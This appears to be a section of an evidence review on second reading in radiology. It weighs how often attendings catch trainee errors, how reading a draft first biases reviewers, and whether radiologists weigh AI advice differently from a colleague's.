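*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found discrepancy rates from about 12% to 50% in studies where a subspecialist reread abdominal scans, although most of those studies concerned particular diseases, usually cancer. If an attending changes 2% of a trainee's reports, the two agree far more often than these subspecialists did with the original readers. This must be partly because attendings on a morning overread leave many debatable points alone, as they probably should. The low rate is still poor evidence that a fresh reader would agree with the other 98%.

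The most useful baseline comes from a hospital that reviewed trainees' and attendings' preliminary reports in the same way. Branstetter, Morgan and colleagues (2007), in *Preliminary Reports in the Emergency Department*, analysed 65,780 of these reports. The radiologist who wrote each final report judged whether any difference from the preliminary one might immediately affect the patient's care. On CT, reviewers found such a difference in 2.0% of trainees' reports, 2.5% of reports by senior attendings working outside their specialty, and 1.8% of reports by junior attendings. The gaps between these rates were not statistically significant.

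This could mean that trainees read emergency CT scans about as well as attendings who specialize in something else, or that reviewers change roughly 2% of any competent radiologist's reports. Reviewers did change weaker readings more often, with a rate of 4.1% for emergency doctors who interpreted CT scans themselves. But if reviewers change a colleague's reports as often as a trainee's, departments cannot attribute a trainee's whole discrepancy rate to inexperience.

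Attendings also miss findings when they read alone. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found that specialists missed 5.7% of findings and trainees 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases readers identified, was 86% overall. A second reader with that sensitivity would catch 86% of the first reader's misses if the two readers missed findings independently.

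In practice the catch rate should be lower, because a fracture faint enough for a trainee to overlook is also harder for an attending to see. Most of the important discrepancies are findings the trainee overlooked. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed treatment were findings the trainee had not mentioned. In *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, 469 of the 661 discrepancies that changed a patient's management were missed findings, and the other 192 were misinterpretations. When the draft omits a finding, the attending has to spot it on the images unaided. Bruno shows a chest X-ray on which even a skilled specialist twice missed a swallowed coin in the patient's oesophagus.

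### Errors that came to light after signing

Measuring what attendings miss requires someone else to examine reports on which the trainee and the attending agreed. These reports are called concordant, but two radiologists can accept a report that is wrong. In *"Concordance" Revisited*, Brown, Dickerson and colleagues had specialists from several medical fields appraise preliminary abdominal CT reports that already counted as concordant.

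Another approach is to collect signed reports that contain errors and check who drafted them. Health Imaging's *Trainee radiologist reports account for 52% of all errors* describes one such study, led by A. Nanapragasam at Newcastle University. The researchers took the 100 most recent cases from a specialist neuroradiology service's discrepancy forum, a meeting where radiologists discuss errors that have come to light. Trainees had drafted and consultants had checked 52% of the erroneous reports, but only 18% of all the service's reports. Consultants had written the rest alone. A checked trainee report was therefore almost five times as likely to reach the forum as a consultant's own report.

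The true difference is probably less than fivefold. *Quality Control in Neuroradiology* (Babiarz and Yousem, 2012) cites earlier studies that found clinically significant errors in 3% to 6% of radiologists' work. Five times that would mean errors in 15% to 30% of checked trainee reports, which is hard to believe of a specialist service. The forum saw only errors that someone had noticed and referred, and colleagues may refer trainee cases more readily because they are useful for teaching. After-hours scans made up 18% of the workload but accounted for more than a third of the errors. If trainees drafted many of those reports, urgency and sicker patients could explain part of the excess.

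The Newcastle researchers suggest that the trainee's report biases the consultant who checks it. They did not count the trainee errors that consultants corrected, so their data do not show what share of errors consultants catch.

Behbahani, however, told RSNA of research in which scans read by a trainee and then an attending had fewer missed findings than scans an attending read alone. This is plausible, since two people have looked at the images. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes research that compared 564 examinations containing errors with a control group. Errors were more common with higher workloads per shift, longer reading times and weekend work. The researchers also tested trainee involvement, but the article does not list it among the significant factors. The control group makes this study more persuasive than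 the forum's tally, and a fivefold effect would have been difficult to overlook.

### The UK audit of emergency abdominal CT

*The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients* (Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2017) provides the best direct evidence on how often attendings catch trainee errors. For this national audit, 109 British radiology departments sent in records of 4,931 patients who had out-of-hours CT scans for abdominal pain in 2013. The surgical group was the 2,363 patients who went on to have a laparotomy, an open operation on the abdomen, and the other 2,568 patients formed the non-surgical group.

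Each patient had a provisional report written by either a trainee, an on-site consultant or a radiologist working remotely for an outside company. In 1,256 cases, an on-site consultant later added a second report, called an addendum. Under the audit's instructions, another consultant at the same hospital was to read the images before seeing either report, then compare all three opinions. The instructions also recommended that this auditor consult a colleague before declaring a major discrepancy, meaning one that changed or could have changed the diagnosis or treatment.

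If the auditor's reading is taken as correct, the cases with an addendum show what the second report achieved.

| Patients and type of error | Errors in provisional reports | Corrected in the addendum | Still wrong in the addendum | New errors in the addendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-surgical, any error | 123 | 75 (61%) | 48 | 26 |
| Surgical, any error | 112 | 72 (64%) | 40 | 13 |
| Non-surgical, major only | 35 | 19 (54%) | 16 | 3 |
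| Surgical, major only | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 | 2 |

Together, consultants corrected 147 of 235 errors (63%) and 64 of 95 major errors (67%). They left 62 errors unchanged. In the other 26 cases, the consultant disagreed with the provisional report but gave a reading that the auditor also rejected.

The last column contains the 39 cases in which the first reporter was right and the reviewing consultant was wrong, 5 of which involved a major error. The first reporter was not always a trainee, so the audit does not show how often a trainee was right against a consultant, but it does show the risk of assuming that the reviewer's version is correct. The provisional report and the addendum differed in 212 cases. The auditor sided with the consultant in 69% of these, with the first reporter in 18% and with neither in 12%. Consultants did better on major errors, resolving 64 and introducing 5.

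The addenda reduced the share of reports with any error from 18.7% to 10.1%, and the share with a major error from 7.6% to 2.9%. Consultants corrected major errors in the reports of 45 surgical patients, but for 14 of these patients the addendum was not available before the operation, and one of the 14 came to harm.

The audit also suggests more harm from errors than studies that look only at corrected reports. Auditors judged that 51 of 204 patients with a major error in the provisional report, corrected or not, had come to harm. The harms included 24 delayed operations and 8 unnecessary ones. The auditors counted delayed diagnosis as harm, so the figure is not directly comparable with the rates of serious harm in other studies.

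### Reports without an addendum

Most patients in the audit had no addendum. The auditor disagreed with 165 of 1,947 reports without one (8.5%) in the non-surgical group and 171 of 1,728 (9.9%) in the surgical group. Many of these reports were probably neither written by trainees nor checked by anyone, so the disagreements are not a reliable count of trainee errors that consultants missed.

Trainees wrote only 887 of the 2,568 provisional reports in the non-surgical group, and consultants and remote radiologists wrote the rest. Trainees wrote between 14% and 46% of the reports without an addendum, depending on how many of the addenda were on trainees' reports.

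If a report has no addendum, a consultant may have checked it and agreed, or nobody may have looked at it again. Of the 61 departments where trainees reported CT scans on call, 48 said the reports were reviewed the next morning or the next working day, and 11 did not answer. Of the 38 departments that used remote radiologists, 22 did not routinely review those radiologists' reports.

The 165 disagreements are not necessarily all errors, either. The auditor disagreed with 9.3% of on-site consultants' own provisional reports across both groups, with 13.0% of trainees' reports, and with 10.1% of addenda. Major discrepancies were also about as common in consultants' own reports (3.1%) as in addenda (2.9%). Much of what looks like failed review may therefore be the ordinary level of disagreement between two consultants. The comparison also suggests that review can bring a provisional report up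 to about the standard of a consultant's own work, though this is tentative because departments did not choose at random which reports received an addendum.

The auditors could be wrong too. The provisional report, the addendum and the auditor all agreed in 510 surgical patients, but the surgeon found something different in 39 of them. Some of those diseases may have been invisible on CT, but all three radiologists may have overlooked others, and the audit could not detect errors that the auditor also made.

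Hindsight can inflate the number of apparent errors. Brady cites a study in which radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know the later findings and in 75% when they did. The auditors were allowed to know what surgeons had found when they read the surgical group's scans, so some may have judged the original reporters too harshly.

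In the audit's non-surgical group, about a fifth of trainees' reports mentioned a discussion with an on-site consultant. The audit as a whole found little evidence that such discussions affected the risk of a discrepancy. Trainees probably asked about their hardest cases, and some discussions went unrecorded, so the discussions may still have helped. But the finding does not support the large effect that the Winthrop comparison implies.

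### What catch rate the evidence supports

The audit's catch rate of 63% is probably too high because it comes from reports that received an addendum. Consultants could leave no addendum if they agreed with a report, so they may have written addenda more often when they found an error. Consistent with this, provisional reports with an addendum contained errors about twice as often as those without (18.7% against 9.1%).

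At the other extreme, if consultants had reviewed and accepted every report without an addendum, they would have corrected only 147 of 571 errors (26%), including 64 of 204 major errors (31%). These rates are surely too low, because consultants wrote many of the reports without an addendum, and those reports probably never had a second review.

If we take the auditor's opinion as correct, the catch rate is therefore between 26% and 63% for all errors and between 31% and 67% for major ones. The upper figures are probably more accurate, but they are based on only 95 major errors. They also combine trainees' reports with those of qualified radiologists and cover only one kind of scan in one country in 2013. None of these studies gives a catch rate for trainee reports alone.

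A reasonable working estimate is thus that attendings catch about two thirds of major errors, though this is probably optimistic. That rate would only narrowly support the claim that attendings catch most of the trainee errors that matter. If 30 in 1,000 preliminary reports contained a major error, 10 would still contain one after the attending signed them.

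## How reading a draft first changes the attending's judgement

If attendings miss about a third of the major errors in preliminary reports, part of the reason must be that some findings are hard to see. But attendings have also usually read the trainee's conclusion before judging the images, which may make them more likely to repeat the trainee's mistake. Hiding the draft could prevent only the misses caused by reading it first, so the benefit depends on how common those misses are.

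### Independent and dependent review

In an independent second reading, the reviewer is "blinded", meaning they form an opinion from the images before learning the first reader's. In a dependent review, the reviewer knows the first opinion from the start. The auditors in the UK study of emergency abdominal CT were told to read independently. Morning overreads are usually dependent, as are daytime sessions in which the trainee presents the case first.

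Researchers do not always use "independent" this strictly. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes English screening as two readers assessing each mammogram independently. Yet for about two thirds of the women in its data, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Anchoring is one of two biases that could let a trainee's error through a dependent review. It means staying too close to the first opinion one is given. *Bias in Radiology* (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, 2018) illustrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge. If people are first asked whether it is longer or shorter than 2,500 metres, their guesses at its exact length will cluster around 2,500. Similarly, an attending who reads a report of "mild colitis" may notice that the bowel looks worse and change the wording to "severe colitis" without asking whether the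 bowel has lost its blood supply.

Alliterative bias means repeating an earlier reader's conclusion. For example, a trainee writes "no fracture", and the attending, expecting to find nothing, glances at the bone and signs. Cooper and colleagues trace the term to a 1967 monograph by Smith. He thought radiologists tend to adopt a colleague's position because they read the earlier report before making up their own minds. Busby and colleagues call the same thing "satisfaction of report".

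A repeated mistake doesn't prove that either bias was at work. Kim and Mansfield collected 656 cases of delayed diagnosis, and in 196 of them (30%) radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*. But Kim and Mansfield attributed only 6% of errors to satisfaction of report, as Busby and colleagues note. Even that figure depends on judging in hindsight what a radiologist was thinking, and it concerns repeat examinations, not overreads.

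### How shared misses add up

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. The share of findings that both readers miss is

shared misses = drafter's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on findings absent from the draft.

If a trainee and an attending each miss 10% of findings, and they miss them independently, the signed reports omit 1% of findings (10% × 10%). If the attending instead misses 40% of the findings the trainee missed, the signed reports omit 4% (10% × 40%), four times as many, even though the trainee still misses 10%.

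The same 4% can arise even when neither reader has seen the other's report, so the draft may not explain the whole difference. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 findings are faint, and each reader misses 40% of the faint ones and none of the others. Each reader then misses 100 findings, or 10%, as before. Both miss 40% × 40% of the 250 faint findings, which is 40, or 4% of the total. To separate the draft's influence from the difficulty of the images, researchers have to compare reviewers who saw the first opinion with reviewers who did not.

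### Experiments with an earlier opinion in view

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, made this comparison with radiologists at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meetings. Some were mammography specialists, and the others had a different specialty or were still trainees.

Each participant judged 12 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Before each one, a screen displayed a percentage for two seconds. The researchers told participants it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer, but a computer had picked it at random. Participants gave an initial estimate, looked at the mammogram and gave a final estimate.

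In the first experiment, with 12 radiologists, the initial estimates followed the random number closely (a correlation of 0.68), which is unsurprising because participants had no other information yet. More worryingly, their estimates were no better than chance after they had seen the mammogram. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a mammogram with cancer gets a higher estimate than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The radiologists scored 0.46.

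The second experiment tested whether these mammograms were too difficult. Another 15 radiologists saw the supposed estimate before half of their mammograms and a blank before the rest. Their AUC was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it. When they had seen a number, an initial estimate 10 points higher went with a final estimate about 5 points higher. Time pressure does not seem to explain the result, because the time allowed for viewing the image made no significant difference.

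A drop from 0.71 to 0.48 is very large, although it rests on about 90 readings in each condition, and 0.71 is not an impressive score. The experiment is also close to a worst case, because following a random number can only do harm, whereas a trainee's report is usually right. Branch and colleagues used random numbers because readers who copied a real radiologist's estimate would have scored well, which would have hidden the effect. They call the result a proof of principle and expect the effect to be subtler in most conditions. Participants also read only 12 mammograms each, so they had little chance to discover that the estimates were worthless, while an attending may work with the same trainee for months.

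The researchers add that radiologists would probably have ignored an estimate from someone outside the profession. A trainee's opinion presumably carries more weight than an outsider's but less than a colleague's.

The randomized trial *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) was a more realistic test, involving 149 pathologists who examine skin biopsies for melanoma. They diagnosed 18 biopsies, then diagnosed the same ones again at least a year later. The second time, they saw a real colleague's diagnosis for some of the biopsies, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier diagnosis.

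Participants who saw a more severe opinion were 1.52 times as likely to make their own diagnosis more severe as when they saw no opinion (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to make it less severe (1.19 to 1.59). Some abandoned correct diagnoses as a result. Participants who had said earlier opinions did not influence them at all showed a similar pattern. The trial is the better evidence that a plausible opinion from a real doctor can change an expert's diagnosis, although it didn't involve radiology or trainees.

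### Mammograms read with and without a trainee

Yee's *How do radiology residents affect mammography reads?* describes a study by Jeffrey Hawley and colleagues at Ohio State University. They compared 28,283 screening mammograms that six attendings read alone with 19,631 that the same attendings read with a trainee. The trainee drafted an interpretation and marked suspicious areas, then reviewed the examinations with the attending in batches.

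| | Attending alone | Attending with trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 14.7% | 18% |
| Cancers found | 161 | 103 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the six attendings recalled significantly more women when they worked with a trainee. The difference in cancers found was not statistically significant. Attendings found one cancer for every 26 women they recalled when reading alone, and one for every 34 when working with a trainee.

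The result was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out that working with a trainee decreased or increased the number of cancers found. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 fewer cancers per 1,000 examinations with a trainee to about 0.9 more.

Hawley's team suggest that anchoring, alliterative bias and framing by the trainee's marks on the image may all have raised the recall rate. The study cannot separate these from one another or from explanations that involve no bias. For example, two people looking at a mammogram will notice more odd-looking spots than one. An attending may also recall a borderline case because a trainee has raised a reasonable worry that can't be quickly dismissed. Yee mentions no random assignment, so the women in the two groups may also have differed. To isolate anchoring, the researchers would have needed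 attendings to read some of the trainees' cases without seeing the draft or the marks.

A higher recall rate suggests that attendings accept too many of a trainee's false alarms. It provides little evidence about whether they overlook what the trainee left out, which is the opposite error and the one that worries people most about drafts.

### Hiding the first reader's decision

Many breast screening programmes have two qualified readers for every mammogram, and only some hide the first reader's decision from the second, which allows much larger comparisons. Cooper and colleagues used records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. Among women at their first screening, when the first reader had recommended recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recommended recall, the second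 reader recommended it for 2.32% of women with the decision visible and 2.33% with it hidden.

Second readers seem to have flagged some cases because the first reader had, but seeing that the first reader had found nothing did not make them less likely to flag a case themselves. This is mildly reassuring about whether attendings would notice omissions in trainee drafts. Counting cancers that came to light within three years, screening found nearly the same share with blinding (82.4%) as without it (82.6%).

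The study was observational, and centres that hid the first reader's decision may have differed in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women at those centres. The researchers also excluded trainee readers.

A Dutch programme that switched between blinded and non-blinded reading each month had a less reassuring result. Cooper and colleagues report that it found 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without. With blinding, cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women, but false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women.

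English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group, whereas the Dutch programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. A Dutch second reader could therefore change the outcome only for a woman whom the first reader had cleared. If the difference was due to blinding, the most likely explanation is that second readers challenged the first reader's decision less often when they could see that she had been cleared. Cooper and colleagues did not find this effect in England. The evidence on omissions is therefore mixed, but the evidence that reviewers copy positive findings is more consistent.

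Attendings may be swayed less by a trainee's opinion than screening readers are by a colleague's. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose whether to look at the first opinion. Readers agreed less when the second was more experienced (the correlation between agreement and the experience gap was −0.395). Mistakes by less experienced first readers could partly explain this, but a skill gap alone would not explain why four of the ten readers the researchers could test agreed with the same partners to a different degree depending on who read first.

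### What a draft adds, and what hiding it costs

A draft can also point the attending to a finding they would have missed. Busby and colleagues note that a first-year trainee may spend 45 minutes to an hour on an abdominal CT that a fourth-year reads in 5 to 10 minutes. The trainee could well notice a small nodule that a faster reader misses.

In the earlier arithmetic, an attending who misses 10% of findings when reading alone would leave only 4% out of the signed report when working from the trainee's draft, even if they miss 40% of what the draft omits. This assumes that the attending keeps everything the trainee got right. A reviewer who is heavily influenced by the draft can therefore still produce a better report than a lone reader, though a worse one than two independent readers would.

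Whether reading a draft first helps the attending depends on how many findings the drafter misses. Suppose an attending working alone would miss 10% of findings, and an attending reviewing a draft fails to catch 40% of the findings the drafter missed. If the drafter misses 30% of findings, the signed report omits 12%, so the attending would have done better without the draft. The draft helps this attending only if the drafter misses fewer than 25%.

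Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, offer some evidence from skin biopsies that seeing a colleague's diagnosis corrects some mistakes as well as causing others. Single specialists reached the reference diagnosis 65.3% of the time. Panels of three reached it 69.2% of the time when members worked independently and 69.9% when each could see the earlier opinions.

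The harm was that wrong diagnoses were more often unanimous. When a panel's diagnosis was wrong, all three members agreed on it in 29.9% of cases if they could see earlier opinions and 19.0% if they could not. Reviewers were also more confident when they agreed with their predecessors. Likewise, if an attending reads the draft first, their agreement with the trainee is weaker evidence that the report is right.

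Independent reading takes more time. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers 46 studies and concludes that departments must weigh the benefit of double reading against the considerable number of working hours it takes. It suggests reserving routine double reading for high-risk examinations. The review groups studies by the second reader's expertise, not by whether that reader was blinded to the first report, and it excludes trainee reports on the grounds that the value of checking them is "hardly debatable". The review as a whole therefore doesn't show whether attendings should see the draft first.

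In one study that comes close to this question, radiologists looking for lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays detected 33% of cases when reading alone, 37% when two read together and 46% when two read independently. Specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 92% when they read alone or together and 87% when two read independently. The daytime session at a shared workstation resembles reading together, which raised detection only slightly in this study.

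*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that blinded second readers in Dutch screening read 99,013 examinations and found 82 cancers that the first readers had missed, or one for roughly every 1,200 extra readings. They also added 530 false alarms. Resolving disagreements takes more time. De Vries and colleagues calculate that a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sends 36 more cases per 1,000 to a third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

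Hiding a trainee's draft should take less work than adding a reader, because the attending has to look at the images anyway. The extra work is forming a full opinion without the draft and then comparing the two. Hawley's team recommend that attendings switch off the trainee's marks and interpret the mammogram before reading the trainee's report. Kerr and colleagues similarly propose a blinded review, followed by discussion if the doctors disagree.

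Changing the order of work will probably help more than warning attendings about bias. Brady notes that de-biasing techniques have failed to reduce diagnostic error in other specialties, and the pathologists who thought themselves immune to bias were no exception. Looking at the images first also keeps the draft's main benefit, since the attending can still add a nodule that only the trainee saw. Busby and colleagues advise considering a second opinion if the earlier report changes the radiologist's mind.

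## Whether radiologists treat advice differently when it comes from AI

The doctors in the anchoring experiments thought a colleague had given the earlier opinion. The second premise of the argument from precedent is that radiologists will treat a machine's opinion in much the same way, which may not be true. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because an algorithm produced it. An attending might therefore check an AI draft less closely than a trainee's because of automation bias, or more closely because of algorithmic aversion.

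Many experiments show that wrong AI advice makes radiologists less accurate. But wrong advice from colleagues misleads doctors too, so this finding doesn't show whether radiologists treat advice differently when it comes from AI. To test that, researchers have to give people the same advice and change only its stated source.

### The same advice under two names

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant worked through eight cases online, each with a chest X-ray, a short patient history and advice that gave the findings and a main diagnosis.

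Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both advisers as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". They told each participant about only one adviser, because the contrast between the two might have led participants to adjust their ratings to match their attitudes to AI.

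For each participant, six randomly chosen cases came with correct advice and two with wrong advice, supported by plausible findings. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with it, how useful and trustworthy it was, and whether they would consult the source again. They could then accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give their own.

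| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rating points for "human" advice over "AI" advice | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Fall in accuracy when the advice was wrong | 40 percentage points | 38 percentage points |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |

Radiologists had a lower opinion of the advice when they believed it came from AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Going by the last two rows of the table, they accepted about half of the wrong advice (137 of 276 cases). The results slightly overstate their accuracy, because the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the radiologist proposed instead.

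Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that participants gave the ratings they thought they should give. Either way, a hospital that asks its radiologists whether they are sceptical of AI will learn little about how carefully they check its work.

Opinions of AI can also become more favorable in one respect and less favorable in another. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes two surveys, six months apart, in a department that had started using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The share of respondents who said the tool made them feel more secure in their reporting rose from 46% to 78%, but the share who thought hiring another trainee would be more beneficial at equal cost also rose, from 71% to 89%. The second question is a rare direct comparison of trainees with AI, but a trainee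 does many jobs besides finding clots, so the answers are weak evidence of whose findings the radiologists would trust.

The 2021 experiment found no significant effect of the advice's source on radiologists' accuracy. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published coefficient, includes odds of a correct diagnosis up to 2.2 times as high with one adviser as with the other.

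### When the advice was always right

A follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), used the same cases and the same two advisers, but all the advice was correct. The 106 radiologists were 3.15 percentage points more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). They were also more confident in their diagnoses, by a highly significant 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

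The advice was never wrong, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the participant agreed with the advice. The 3-point gain, if real, could therefore mean that radiologists defer slightly more to AI, which would make them less accurate whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that radiologists felt more confident because they assumed the AI examined the image differently from a human, which made its agreement stronger confirmation.

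This time radiologists rated the two advisers about equally. One possible reason is that the participants in 2021 had seen some wrong advice. For correct advice without markings on the image, Gaube and colleagues found that the AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first study and 5.28 in the second, while Dr. Johnson's barely changed (5.28 and 5.26). The same mistakes seem to have lowered ratings of the AI more than ratings of the human. The two studies took place two years apart with different people, so this is only suggestive, but *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work by Madhavan and Wiegmann that found the same pattern at identical error rates.

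If so, an attending who finds an error in an AI draft may lower their opinion of the software more than they would of a trainee who made the same error. It is less clear whether the attending would then check the next draft more carefully, since the radiologists in the 2021 study rated the AI lower but still followed its advice.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two more recent experiments that measured how long members of the public took to agree or disagree with advice on whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. The researchers attributed the advice either to AI or to people, who were described as other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. A separate group of 46 people took part in each experiment.

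Participants took longer to respond to AI advice than to radiologists' advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and concluded that participants required slightly more evidence before responding to AI. The supposed source of the advice had little effect on their decisions. It made no difference to agreement in the first experiment. In the second, when the bone was intact and the advice was correct, participants agreed with radiologists 92% of the time and with AI 88% of the time.

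The participants were lay people making quick decisions, so the results may not apply to attendings. But they slightly preferred human advice only when it came from experts. An attending's preference for a human drafter over a machine could likewise depend on the human drafter's expertise.

### How much weight radiologists give AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI prediction moved radiologists from their own opinion and how far it should have moved them, whereas Gaube's experiments measured whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through remote-reading companies, to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.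 They did this with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI matched that standard better than 78% of the participants did. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve participants' answers on average, although seeing the clinical history did. Participants' probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Its predictions improved their answers when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

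To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's prediction if the abnormality is present divided by its probability if the abnormality is absent. An ideal reasoner would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on their own, to 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than they gave themselves. The researchers call this automation neglect. The best-fitting model also assumed that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

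For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI gives a prediction that is eight times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the prediction reflects something entirely new, the probability should rise to 67%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights raises it only to 34%. If it reflects the same shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the probability should stay at 20%, but the radiologist still raises it to 34%.

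This result is compatible with Gaube's finding that radiologists accepted half of the wrong advice they saw, because the two studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists gave the AI enough weight across all cases, including those where it was wrong. Someone can give a good adviser too little weight overall and still accept some of its wrong advice. The tasks also differed, and a number beside one abnormality is probably easier to discount than a complete diagnosis with supporting findings.

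The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show that radiologists neglect AI advice more than they would neglect a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that people often discount advice from other people too. An attending reading a trainee's draft also has to judge how much of it is based on the same shadow the attending sees on the image, and might likewise count that evidence twice.

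The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's opinion with their own, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Although their AI gave probabilities, not reports, the result is a reason not to assume that a radiologist and an AI together will do better than either alone.

### Wrong advice before and after a first reading

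In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

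Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues also tested timing in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms on their own, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations plus heatmaps, coloured overlays showing the areas that most influenced the AI. The sessions were at least a month apart. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but believable.

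Each AI session therefore included 360 readings with altered advice, or 60 mammograms for each of six radiologists. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the recommendation before reaching a decision and followed the wrong advice 36.1% of the time (65 of 180). In the other half, the radiologist saw the recommendation after a first reading and abandoned a correct answer for the wrong advice 33.9% of the time (61 of 180).

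The first figure probably includes some cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category even without advice. The second excludes those cases by definition, so seeing the advice later may have protected radiologists even less than the two figures suggest. This counts against the idea that attendings can avoid a draft's influence by looking at the images first. Pesapane's team still recommend reading the images without AI first and recording that reading in writing, which would at least show when a radiologist had changed a correct answer.

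With heatmaps, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the heatmap session always came last. Without heatmaps, the most experienced readers were less susceptible than the least experienced (30.0% against 41.7% when the advice came first), but each group had only two people. The researchers acknowledge that the AI made far more errors than a real product would and that half of the cases were cancers. The experiment shows that plausible wrong advice can overturn a correct reading, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

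In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for each change. When they changed the category, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. This gives slight reason to suspect that Gaube's more confident radiologists felt reassured without looking at the image again.

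AI can also influence what a doctor recommends without changing what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees with misleading estimates of cancer risk. Trainees changed their plan for the patient to fit the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct BI-RADS category. A reviewer who checks each finding in a draft could similarly accept a bad recommendation at the end of it.

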